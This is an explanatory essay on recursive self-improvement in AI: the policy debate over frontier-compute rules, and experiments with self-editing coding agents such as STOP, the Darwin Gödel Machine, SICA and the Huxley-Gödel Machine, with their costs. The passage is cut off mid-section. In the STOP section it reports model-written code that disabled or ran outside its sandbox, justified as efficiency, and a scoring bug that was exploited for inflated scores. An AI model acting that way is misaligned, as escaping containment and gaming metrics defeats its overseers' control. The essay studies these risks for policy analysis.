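# Does dangerous recursive self-improvement require frontier-scale compute?

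## What exactly is being claimed, and what would make it true?

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), an AI system improves itself or its successor, and the improved system carries out the next round. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that machines able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite would raise its expected utility. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace such proposals forward to present-day agents, which use language models to edit their own prompts, tools and control programs.

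Politicians and companies now argue over whether to slow or forbid recursive self-improvement, and over who the rules should cover. Some proposals cover only the largest developers, often because their supporters believe that self-improvement that matters takes frontier-scale compute, the amount of processing power for AI work that only those few developers have. Whether that is true depends heavily on what "self-improvement", "compute" and "danger" mean, and people in this debate use all three words loosely.

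### What a loop can change

A modern AI agent consists of a base model and a scaffold. The base model is a trained language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights. The scaffold, which some papers call a harness, is the code, prompts, tools and control loop around the model. Ren and colleagues write the weights at step *t* as θ<sub>t</sub> and the scaffold as Σ<sub>t</sub>, so an improvement changes either θ<sub>t</sub> to θ<sub>t+1</sub> or Σ<sub>t</sub> to Σ<sub>t+1</sub>.

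Scaffold changes are usually faster to make and easier to undo. An agent that loses track of files during long jobs might write itself a note-taking tool and keep the tool if its test scores rise. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program, works roughly like this. The weights stay fixed, so anyone who can call the model can try this.

Weight changes are slower but carry over better from task to task. The system generates training examples or rewards, and a round of training uses them to update the model's weights. This requires access to the weights, either by owning the model or by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

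A loop can also improve the research process that produces the next model. The AI system proposes experiments, writes training code and interprets the results. This produces a new model, possibly with a different design, rather than an edited copy of the old one. Most of the fear about recursive self-improvement concerns this kind of loop.

Whatever it changes, the loop needs verification, which means running the changed system on test tasks to find out whether the change helped. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a 1980s program, could modify its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues note that it relied heavily on its user to throw out the bad ones. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found the same bottleneck. Self-training works where a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and gets worse where none can. They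 call improvement against a fixed external test "bounded self-refinement", and keep "open-ended" RSI for loops that also change their own standard of improvement. Nearly all the papers they surveyed study the bounded kind, but Chen, Wang and Qu warn that they can see frontier companies' internal work only as far as it is published.

### One term, several meanings

In a July note from METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, two researchers collected definitions of RSI. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use the term for any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for fully autonomous growth. The researchers dropped RSI as a technical term and asked instead whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". *What do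 people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* separates "easy" RSI, where AIs replace human researchers and build other, better AIs, from "hard" RSI, where a system redesigns itself while keeping its memories and goals.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, draws the most useful distinction for this question, between weak and strong recursion. In a November 2026 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he calls recursion weak when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Ironworkers used iron to make iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. Recursion is strong when a technology can autonomously plan and carry out the development of its successor, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. Ball used the term more loosely nine months earlier in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, which treated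 the automation of AI research as a single subject.

The reaction to one study shows how much turns on this. In November METR reported on an 11-week assessment of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that Anthropic's benchmark capabilities had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, answered her own title with "might be". Ball read the same finding as good evidence of weak recursion and almost no evidence of strong recursion, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and he suspects that people still do most of the specifying. There is little factual disagreement here. Rodriguez describes a process approaching a threshold, and Ball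 denies that anyone has crossed it. (Ball does have a policy conclusion in view, namely that governments should not ban the weak kind.)

This ambiguity is a practical problem for legislators. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count as RSI, and whether it would if the agent also ran the experiments and selected the best results. Under the broad definition, the claim that RSI requires frontier compute is false, since a student using a coding assistant to improve a small model would qualify. The claim is worth testing only for loops that sustain themselves or produce something dangerous.

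### Which compute?

AI developers use computing power for at least three purposes. They use training compute for a model's final training run, experiment compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run a finished model. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and experiment and inference compute can be measured in the same unit.

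By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, and running the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it reads or writes. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, only the active ones count. The examples below use illustrative figures because the largest developers rarely publish the real ones.

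| Kind of compute | Example | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training | One final run: 300 billion active parameters, 50 trillion tokens | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Experiment | One small test of an idea: 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Inference | One long agent task: 300 billion active parameters, 10 million tokens | 10<sup>19</sup> |

"Requires frontier compute" might mean that nobody can train a competitive successor without roughly 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or that nobody can find out which research ideas work without large experiments. If a new method's benefit appears only at one-tenth of the final scale, a single trial takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, as much as a hundred thousand of the small tests in the table.

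The claim might also be about inference. One agent task uses little compute by these standards, but 100,000 agents that each complete one such task a day would use about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year, more than the training run. This matters because the standard picture of runaway progress involves a large workforce of agents. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought Research imagines thousands or millions of copies of a top-level AI researcher, whereas today perhaps a few dozen people drive the biggest innovations.

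A project may need some of these kinds of compute but not others. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model and edits its scaffold needs compute for inference, including the inference used in verification, but not for training, because another company has already trained the model. Building a better base model may require all three kinds.

In its study, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. Ball replied that AI research also runs on inference compute, which every frontier developer has expanded enormously. METR's finding therefore counts against one explanation of why Anthropic sped up, but it does not show that a company with a hundredth of Anthropic's chips could have done the same.

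### The two arguments

A frontier-only rule applies only to developers or models above a high threshold of compute, revenue or capability. The compute-based argument for such rules on self-improvement is as follows.

1. The danger comes from improvement that sustains itself, each round making the next one possible.
2. Improvement of that kind requires better and better base models, because edits to a scaffold run out.
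3. Better base models require frontier-scale compute.
4. Therefore rules on frontier developers reach every dangerous case.

In November, danielms (2026) published a short and unusually direct version of the claim in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*. The post argues that current open-weight models are not intelligent enough, and cannot work for long enough, to start improving themselves recursively. It adds that companies behind the frontier could not use them for RSI anyway, because training and research take too much compute. It proposes stopping frontier development and leaving open-weight models alone. The author discloses working at a company that serves open-weight models, which is some reason to check the premises but not to reject them.

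If the premises hold, enforcement looks comparatively easy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that large-scale AI work needs thousands of specialised chips in power-hungry data centres. Governments can detect and measure that hardware and deny people access to it, and only a few firms make the chips. Data, algorithms and trained models are much easier to copy. But the paper also lists algorithmic progress, hardware progress and narrow dangerous models that need little compute among the limits of this approach.

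One can also defend a frontier-only rule without the premise about compute. Jeremy Howard, in a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced, argued that a company which has the best model and wants to slow things down should make sure that its own organisation cannot use that model for frontier research. What matters there is who holds the most capable model, however much computing it took. (Howard does not want a slowdown. He was criticising Anthropic for letting itself use its top model in this way.)

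The opposing case uses a different idea of danger from the start:

1. A loop is dangerous if it lifts a system past a level of ability at which the system can do serious harm, even if the gains then stop.
2. Open-weight models are already close enough to such levels, or soon will be, that a modest gain would carry them across.
3. Scaffold changes and light retraining can supply that gain without frontier-scale compute.
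4. The cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling.
5. Therefore people outside the frontier companies can run dangerous loops, and frontier-only rules miss them.

The premise about open-weight models has at least some support. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) put the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open-weight one, and reported that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Anyone can retrain a downloaded model to remove the restraints its developer trained into it. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* says that smaller companies can in effect multiply their compute severalfold by training on the outputs of larger models. This requires a better model to copy, however, so it helps smaller companies catch up much more than it helps them overtake.

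Both arguments have a weakness. The frontier-only argument relies on the word "frontier", whose meaning changes over time. Suppose a self-sustaining loop takes a fixed amount of compute that only three companies have today. The frontier-only premise is then true now, but becomes false once a fourth company can afford that much compute or better algorithms reduce the amount needed. The danielms post specifies *current* open-weight models, but a statute may stay in force for a decade. The opposing argument is weak on the size of the gain. Even if a small team can start a loop cheaply, that doesn't show how far the loop will go, and a loop that raises a coding score by a few points may not increase the ability to do harm.

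### Two meanings of "dangerous"

In one sense, a self-improvement loop is dangerous because progress becomes too fast to oversee. OpenAI warned in its 2023 Preparedness Framework, quoted in Transformer, that a "concentrated burst of capability gains could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react." Rodriguez explains that a more capable model does more of the research, so its successor arrives sooner, and each round leaves less time to check a model before it starts work on the next.

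In the other sense, a loop is dangerous because of what the resulting system can do. A system that can break into hospital networks is a threat whether the improvement that produced it accelerated or stalled after two rounds. Ball accepts that weak recursion can be dangerous in this sense, and he thinks it could significantly raise the risks from top systems in areas such as cryptography, biomedicine and chemical design.

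The feedback ratio helps distinguish these. It is the gain from one round of improvement divided by the gain from the previous round. If the ratio stays at a fixed value below 1, the gains shrink toward zero and their total approaches a limit. If it stays at 1 or above, the gains do not shrink.

With a first gain *g* and a constant ratio *r* below 1, the total gain approaches *g* / (1 − *r*). In an invented example, an agent passes 40% of a test of hacking skill, serious harm becomes possible at 55%, the first round adds 10 points and the ratio is 0.5. The agent gains 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and levels off near 60%. Although its gains shrink every round, it reaches the 55% threshold in the second. If it started at 30%, it would level off near 50% and never reach the threshold. For danger in this sense, the starting point matters as much as the ratio, and it depends mostly on the base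 model.

The answer on compute can therefore also depend on whether the concern is runaway progress or a fixed level of harm. Evidence that self-improvement loops slow down and stop is reassuring about the first but much less so about the second. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the current loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, but he still expects extremely rapid progress. Noah Smith, who published that essay, has since said in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that he increasingly doubts the runaway question is the right one to argue about. In their July note, METR's researchers are less confident than Naam. They looked at limits on data, training compute, inference compute and experiments, did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

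If the worry is runaway progress, the frontier-only case starts out fairly strong, because a loop that must keep producing better base models seems likely to need a lot of compute of every kind. If the worry is a fixed level of harm, frontier developers will probably still reach it first, since they start from better models. But others can follow, and they could need very little compute, because they only have to close the gap between the best model they can download and the dangerous level.

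The remedies differ as well. One example comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants a law that binds only frontier companies. Under it, a much more capable model could not help build the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. This waiting period would lengthen every round of self-improvement, which makes sense if the danger lies in the speed of the process. It would do nothing about a small team that needs two rounds on a downloaded model. As a separate measure for the frontier companies, Amodei proposes compulsory testing for dangerous abilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

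## How do agents that rewrite their own code work, and how much do they gain?

An agent that rewrites its own code needs a rule for deciding which rewrites to keep. The Gödel machine keeps a rewrite only if it can prove that the rewrite is useful, while present-day agents decide based on test scores.

### From proofs to tests

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives the machine two parts at the start: a routine that works on whatever task the machine has, and a proof searcher. The searcher reasons from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, whatever its designer knows about the environment, and a utility function. A typical utility function is the reward the machine can expect from the present time step *t* to the end of its life at *T*:

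*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

The proof searcher works through candidate rewrites, each paired with a candidate proof, until it finds a proof that switching now gives higher utility than keeping the current code. The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

A machine that leaves its code alone keeps searching and might find a better rewrite later, so the value of leaving the code alone includes those possible later rewrites. A proof that switching now is better therefore also shows that waiting is not worthwhile. On this basis, Schmidhuber claims that each accepted rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

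The drawback is that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, and a real machine also runs out of time and memory. Agents built on language models face a more basic problem, because nobody has axioms from which to derive how a model with billions of weights will respond to a new tool. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which sounds useful but may confuse an agent if it was designed for a different set-up. The practical way to find out whether such a tool helps is to try it.

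Testing rewrites by trying them out assumes that an agent can start over after a failure, which Schmidhuber did not assume. His machine has a single life, so it can't recover time lost to a bad rewrite. A coding agent can attempt the same bug repeatedly on fresh copies of the same files, and its developers can discard a version that breaks. But a test score is only an estimate of usefulness, affected by luck and scoring mistakes.

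### A program that improves programs

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), from Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, is a simple loop of this kind. Its basic unit is an "improver", a program that takes a current solution *s* to some task, a function *u* that scores solutions, and a language model *L*. It returns a new and preferably better solution:

*s*′ = *I*(*u*, *s*, *L*)

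The first improver, which the researchers wrote by hand, asks the model for several candidate solutions, scores them all and returns the best.

An improver is itself a piece of code, so it can also be the thing that an improver works on. This only requires a way to score improvers. Zelikman and colleagues use the average score of the solutions that an improver produces over a set *D* of ordinary tasks, which they call its meta-utility:

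*û*(*I*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*))

Each round then applies the current improver to its own code, with the meta-utility as the score to raise:

*I*<sub>*t*</sub> = *I*<sub>*t*−1</sub>(*û*, *I*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *L*)

Their main test was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A program receives strings of ten bits, each labeled according to whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4 as the model, average performance on unseen puzzles rose over the first three rounds, but with weaker models it fell. The researchers then applied one of the better improvers, unchanged, to five other tasks. It beat the hand-written improver on all five, by amounts that varied a lot. On 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, it scored 75.1%,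 against 21.2% for the hand-written one. On a version of the quadratic assignment problem, which matches facilities to locations, it scored 22.1%, against 20.6%.

The improvers that GPT-4 wrote used familiar search methods. Some kept the best few solutions and extended each one, some combined parts of earlier solutions as a genetic algorithm does, and some took more risks early in the search than later. Zelikman and colleagues did not think these programs were better than what experts write by hand. They also declined to call STOP full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes.

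STOP also showed how a loop that relies on test scores can go wrong. Such a loop keeps whatever scores well, including a program that exploits a bug in the scoring, so it can go wrong without any bad intent. One generated program returned its predictions as an array of the wrong shape, and the scoring code reported an accuracy of over 1,000%. When the researchers sampled 10,000 improvements from GPT-4, 0.42% contained code that ran outside the sandbox, a restricted environment meant to confine the program. In comments that discussed removing the sandbox, the model gave efficiency or something similar as the reason.

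### The Darwin Gödel Machine, step by step

STOP keeps one improver at a time and works on small algorithmic puzzles. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps every working version of a coding agent and tests them on software tasks. Its first agent is deliberately simple, with a language model and two tools, one that runs shell commands and one that views or overwrites whole files. DGM then runs for 80 iterations and produces one new agent in each.

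1. The program keeps an archive, which at first holds only the starting agent.
2. It picks a parent from the archive at random, with odds that favour agents that score well and have few working children.
3. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up like a feature request to a software project.
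4. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
5. The child attempts 10 tasks, to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140, for 200 in all.
6. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. Otherwise the program discards it.

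These are the stages for SWE-bench. The second benchmark, Polyglot, uses a shorter sequence of 10 and then 50 tasks.

The rule for choosing parents gives each agent a weight *w*, which depends on its score *α* (a fraction between 0 and 1) and on the number *n* of its children that can still edit code:

*w* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(*α* − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises most steeply around a score of 50%. The second factor is smaller for agents with more working children. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

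Suppose the archive holds two agents. Agent A solves 50% of its tasks and agent B solves 30%, and neither has children. A's weight is 1/(1 + e<sup>0</sup>) = 0.5, and B's is 1/(1 + e<sup>2</sup>) ≈ 0.119, so the program picks A as the parent about 81% of the time. Once A has four working children, its weight falls to 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.1, and the program picks B about 54% of the time, even though B is still much weaker.

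This spreads the search over many lines of descent, because an edit that lowers the score may make a better edit possible later. In the main run, at least two of the best agent's ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents.

In this loop, the agent can edit its own tools, prompts and workflow, but not the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the instructions for diagnosis. *Hyperagents* (2026), a follow-up, points out that people wrote those instructions specifically for coding benchmarks, which limits the DGM in other fields. Its system lets the agent edit the corresponding step. The original system is recursive only in that a better coding agent may also be better at editing its own code.

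### What the Darwin Gödel Machine gained

Zhang and colleagues ran the loop on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects, and an agent passes a task if its changes satisfy tests it has not seen. Polyglot has smaller tasks in several programming languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model whose weights stayed fixed, did all the self-editing. It also attempted the SWE-bench tasks, while OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the Polyglot ones.

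After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On the full Polyglot set, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench agent roughly matched the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, but did worse than the best closed commercial systems of the time.

The Polyglot run also shows how much a small test can overstate the winner's improvement. On the 50 tasks that guided the search, the score rose 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full set, the same agent gained 16.5 points, nearly a third less. Such a drop is expected after picking the best of many agents by a noisy score, because the winner's score is usually partly luck. The SWE-bench result comes from a subset of that benchmark and probably contains some luck too. The first 60 tasks also cover a rather narrow range, with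 35 from Django, a web framework, and 25 from Sphinx, a documentation tool.

The edits were sensible and fairly ordinary. The agent could now view a range of lines instead of a whole file, and replace a particular string instead of overwriting the whole file. It also began to make several attempts at a task and use another language model call to choose among them. Later versions looked at earlier attempts before making new ones.

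Most competent engineers would think of these changes, and the starting agent conspicuously lacked them. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the same starting scaffold, it solved 19.0% of 200 tasks, no better than the older model had done. In the scaffold that the DGM produced, it solved 59.5%. So a good part of the improvement came from removing a handicap that the researchers had deliberately built in to have something clear to measure.

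Trying several times also takes more inference compute per task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their better agents generally cost more to run, although some expensive agents did worse than cheap ones. Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, cites recent evaluations in which automatic scaffold changes did not beat using more inference compute on each task, and sometimes overfitted badly. Extra compute does not explain the finer editing tools, but some of the DGM's gain may come from finding a good way to use more compute.

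### How much of the gain came from recursion?

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which mattered. In one variant, the original agent made every edit, so improvements to later agents never improved the editing. Another had no archive and always continued from the latest version that still worked. A third kept the archive but always chose the best-scoring agent as the parent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
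|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed editor | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always the best parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain on SWE-bench came from ordinary search, not recursive self-improvement. A variant without recursion, in which an unchanging agent proposed changes to other agents and tests identified the good ones, gained 19 points. Letting each agent edit itself added the other 11, which is a real contribution if it holds up.

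The archive mattered more. Without it, the loop gained only 3 points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot, because later agents inherited bad edits, which made further edits harder. Bad edits were common even in the full system, where only 51.3% of new agents could still edit code at a basic level. The share was 32.5% in both the fixed-editor and no-archive variants. This difference is some evidence that better agents make better editors.

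It is less clear how reliable the 11-point difference is. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full Polyglot run three times and got a mean of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the full system's result on that benchmark was not a fluke. The SWE-bench comparison appears to rest on one run of each version. With 200 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points from task sampling alone, and chance variation in the edits the model proposes adds to that. The full run also cost about twice as much as either the fixed-editor or the no-archive run. The direction of the effect is plausible and agrees with the Polyglot results, but another run could easily give a different split between search and recursion.

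### Do the improvements carry over?

The agent might have learned only the quirks of its test tasks, which would make it of little use elsewhere. This was of some concern because o1 saw the failed task's hidden tests when it wrote its diagnosis. But o1 was instructed to propose general improvements, and Zhang and colleagues found no memorised answers when they read the logs and the edits.

The DGM's transfer tests are better evidence. The agent it developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent and 30.7% for the agent developed on Polyglot itself. The agent developed on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, where it scored 24.5% and the starting agent scored 20.0%.

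Transfer between models was just as uneven. The scaffold from the SWE-bench run raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 40 points and o3-mini's by 10. The scaffold from the Polyglot run, whose versions had all attempted their tasks with o3-mini, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score only from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, which seems generous for gains of little more than one point. Perhaps the Polyglot edits made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models did not share.

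Where transfer works, it affects who can run such loops. The DGM's code is public, so someone who copies it gets the benefit of the search without paying for the search, and can swap in a better model when one comes out.

### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, which came out at about the same time as the DGM and uses a simpler rule, in which the best agent so far always makes the next edit. The test score counts for half of an agent's rating, and low cost and speed count for a quarter each. An agent that runs out of time loses half its total. The agent making the edit also reads the archive of earlier versions and their results and decides what to change, whereas the DGM uses a separate model for that decision.

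SICA's score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to 53% over 15 iterations, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It reached 47% at iteration 9, fell to 27% at iteration 13 and peaked at 53% at iteration 14. The seven versions from iteration 9 onward average about 45%, which is probably a fairer estimate of what the loop achieved than the peak.

SICA's useful edits resemble the DGM's. Its first version could only overwrite whole files, and it soon wrote itself a tool for changing parts of them. Later it built a tool that finds where code defines a given name. The two research groups used different search rules, but both got large gains partly by fixing the same weakness in their starting agents.

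Robeyns and colleagues also tested SICA on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, but it improved very little. The system had access to o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, and in many runs the main agent just passed the question to it. At its highest effort setting, o3-mini alone scores 87% on the mathematics test and 79% on the science test, while the whole agent averaged 76% before any self-editing. The researchers suspect that some of the reasoning steps the agent added to its scaffold interrupted the model's own reasoning and made the answers worse. Scaffold edits seem to help most on tasks that involve files and tools, and least on tasks the model solves almost entirely through its own reasoning.

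### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

SICA and the DGM both treat a good test score as a sign that an agent will have good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) challenge that assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. An agent that scores well can still be poor at improving itself, and a mediocre agent may contain a change that later versions can build on. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) therefore judges a potential parent by its whole clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

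The quantity they would like to know is how good the best agent in a clade will eventually be. They estimate it by pooling every test that any member of the clade has taken:

estimate for a clade = tasks solved by all its members / tasks attempted by all its members

In an invented example, agent A solved 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants solved 8 of 40, so its clade solved 14 of 50, or 28%. Agent B solved 4 of 10 and its descendants solved 24 of 40, for a clade total of 28 of 50, or 56%. Selecting parents by their own scores would favor A, while the HGM would favor B.

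The program chooses a clade by Thompson sampling. It draws a plausible success rate for each clade at random, with a wider spread for clades that have fewer test results, and picks the clade with the highest draw. It therefore sometimes picks a little-tested clade over one with a higher measured success rate. As the budget runs down, the draws cluster more tightly around the estimates, and the search concentrates on the clades that have done best.

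The HGM also separates making agents from testing them. SICA and the DGM run each new agent on a batch of tasks as soon as it is created, even if it fails the first nine. The HGM assigns one task at a time to whichever agent looks most worth testing. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents in the tree. Under that rule, 800 tests allow about 55 agents.

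Wang and colleagues prove that a program with access to the true value of each clade could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent counts, that tests are repeatable, that searching for proofs uses no resources, and that each self-edit uses one unit of a fixed budget. HGM only estimates this value, so the theorem supports using it as a target but does not guarantee that any particular edit helps.

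To check the estimate, Wang and colleagues measured how well each method's score for an agent correlated with the best result among that agent's descendants. On the DGM's 60 SWE-bench tasks, with more weight given to agents with more tests, the correlation was 0.78 for the HGM, 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for the DGM. Without the weighting, the three were much closer, at 0.51, 0.44 and 0.41. On Polyglot, the HGM was well ahead with or without the weighting.

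All three methods then ran from the same starting agent, with GPT-5 making the edits and the smaller GPT-5 mini attempting the tasks. The starting agent solved 40% of the 60 tasks. SICA reached 50.0% (30 tasks), the DGM 53.3% (32) and the HGM 56.7% (34). A difference of two tasks is weak evidence of which search rule is best, and SICA also hit repeated errors less than halfway through its budget. The evidence that the HGM is more efficient is stronger, since it used less than half of the DGM's processor time. On Polyglot, where the HGM also came first, models from the open-weight Qwen3-Coder family did both the editing and the solving, so none of the three methods requires a closed model.

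Wang and colleagues also ran a larger search on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using GPT-5 mini. The starting agent solved 53.2% of the tasks. After 8,000 task attempts, the best agent solved 61.4%, and no other GPT-5 mini agent on the leaderboard did better at the time. The gain of 8.2 points is much smaller than the DGM's 30, but the starting agent was much stronger. Because the same tasks had guided the search, the researchers also tested the best agent on 207 tasks the search had never used, from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite. It solved 40.1% of them, against 34.8% for the starting agent.

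The paper's claim of "human-level" agent design rests on this second benchmark. On the 207 new tasks, SWE-agent, a leading system designed by people, solved 39.6% with the same model. The HGM's agent solved one more task. This result is notable for an automatic search and supports parity with good human engineers, but it doesn't show that the search found anything they couldn't have found. Wang and colleagues caution that both human and automatic designs may overfit these benchmarks. The tasks may also have leaked into models' training data, so the team also tried a more recent benchmark, SWE-bench-Live Lite. With a newer model, GPT-5.1 Codex mini, their agent solved 27.0%, compared with 24.7% for the previous best entry.

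### Where the scores stand now

All these results come from models released between 2023 and 2025, and their absolute scores are now out of date. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey from August, marks the SICA and DGM figures as subset results and lists several newer systems above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. One of them, Live-SWE-agent, writes its own tools while it works on a task and rose from 70.6% to 75.4%. MemCoder, which draws on the history of code changes, rose from 68.4% to 77.8%.

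*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (October 2026) cites a later self-improving system that solved 47 of the 60 tasks the HGM used (78.3%), compared with the HGM's 34. It ran on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose name indicates that it has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time. The two systems differ in both model and search method, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference produced the extra 13 solved tasks. But the model is far below frontier scale, and it did better in a self-improvement loop than GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini had a year earlier.

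## What do these experiments cost in money and computing?

The search that solved 47 of 60 SWE-bench tasks with a small Qwen model took about four days on eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports computing time in hours because the team ran an open-weight model themselves, with support from academic computing centres in Germany. Groups that rent a closed model by the token usually report dollars. In Meta Agent Search, the search program from the Automated Design of Agentic Systems project, a fixed agent designs other agents. *Learn Like Humans* (Hou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) puts its cost at about $300. *Gödel Agent* (2024) reports a cost of about $15 for an agent that revised its own code 30 times. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) cost far more, according to Zhang and colleagues.

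| System | What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel Agent | 30 self-edits, four question sets | about $15 |
| Meta Agent Search | 25 rounds, the same four question sets | about $300 |
| DGM | One run of 80 new agents on SWE-bench | about $22,000 and two weeks |
| DGM, fixed editor or no archive | One run of either variant on SWE-bench | about $10,000 |
| DGM, tests only | 60 SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $350 |
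| DGM, tests only | 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini | $5 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, rerun by Liu and colleagues | 200 task attempts and 24 self-edits | 93 hours (SWE-bench) or 44 hours (Polyglot) on eight H100s |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 200 task attempts and 24 self-edits | 96 hours (SWE-bench) or 40 hours (Polyglot) on eight H100s |

Much of this range comes from differences between the tasks. In the $15 and $300 runs, GPT-3.5, an old and cheap model, answered short questions on reading, school mathematics, general knowledge and graduate science. A coding agent, by contrast, may process millions of tokens to fix one bug. Coding tasks also differ in cost. The DGM's SWE-bench tests cost 70 times as much as its Polyglot tests, partly because the two sets of tests used different models.

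Some very low figures leave out most of the work. Hou and colleagues estimate that their own method, which makes a single pass over an agent's mistakes, costs about $2.20 on the same four question sets. This covers the model calls used to diagnose mistakes and write new instructions, but not those used to attempt the questions or to find which version of the instructions works best. The estimate is therefore not comparable with the $15 and $300 figures, which appear to include testing.

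A widely repeated figure of $50 has a similar problem. Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, used an automated loop to improve its scaffold for Kimi K3, an open-weight model. According to the blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, the loop took 17 hours and about $50 of compute, and raised the score on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 69 to 79 out of 89. But in Cline's *Recursive Self Improvement for Coding Agents*, the $49.80 appears to be the price of only the run that earned the final score, because Cline compares it with the price of running the same benchmark on Claude Fable 5 ($552) and GPT-5.6 Terra ($400). The whole loop probably cost more. If it ran the full benchmark five times, the tests alone would have cost about $250, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the closed model that led the work, would have added to that.

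### Where the Darwin Gödel Machine's money went

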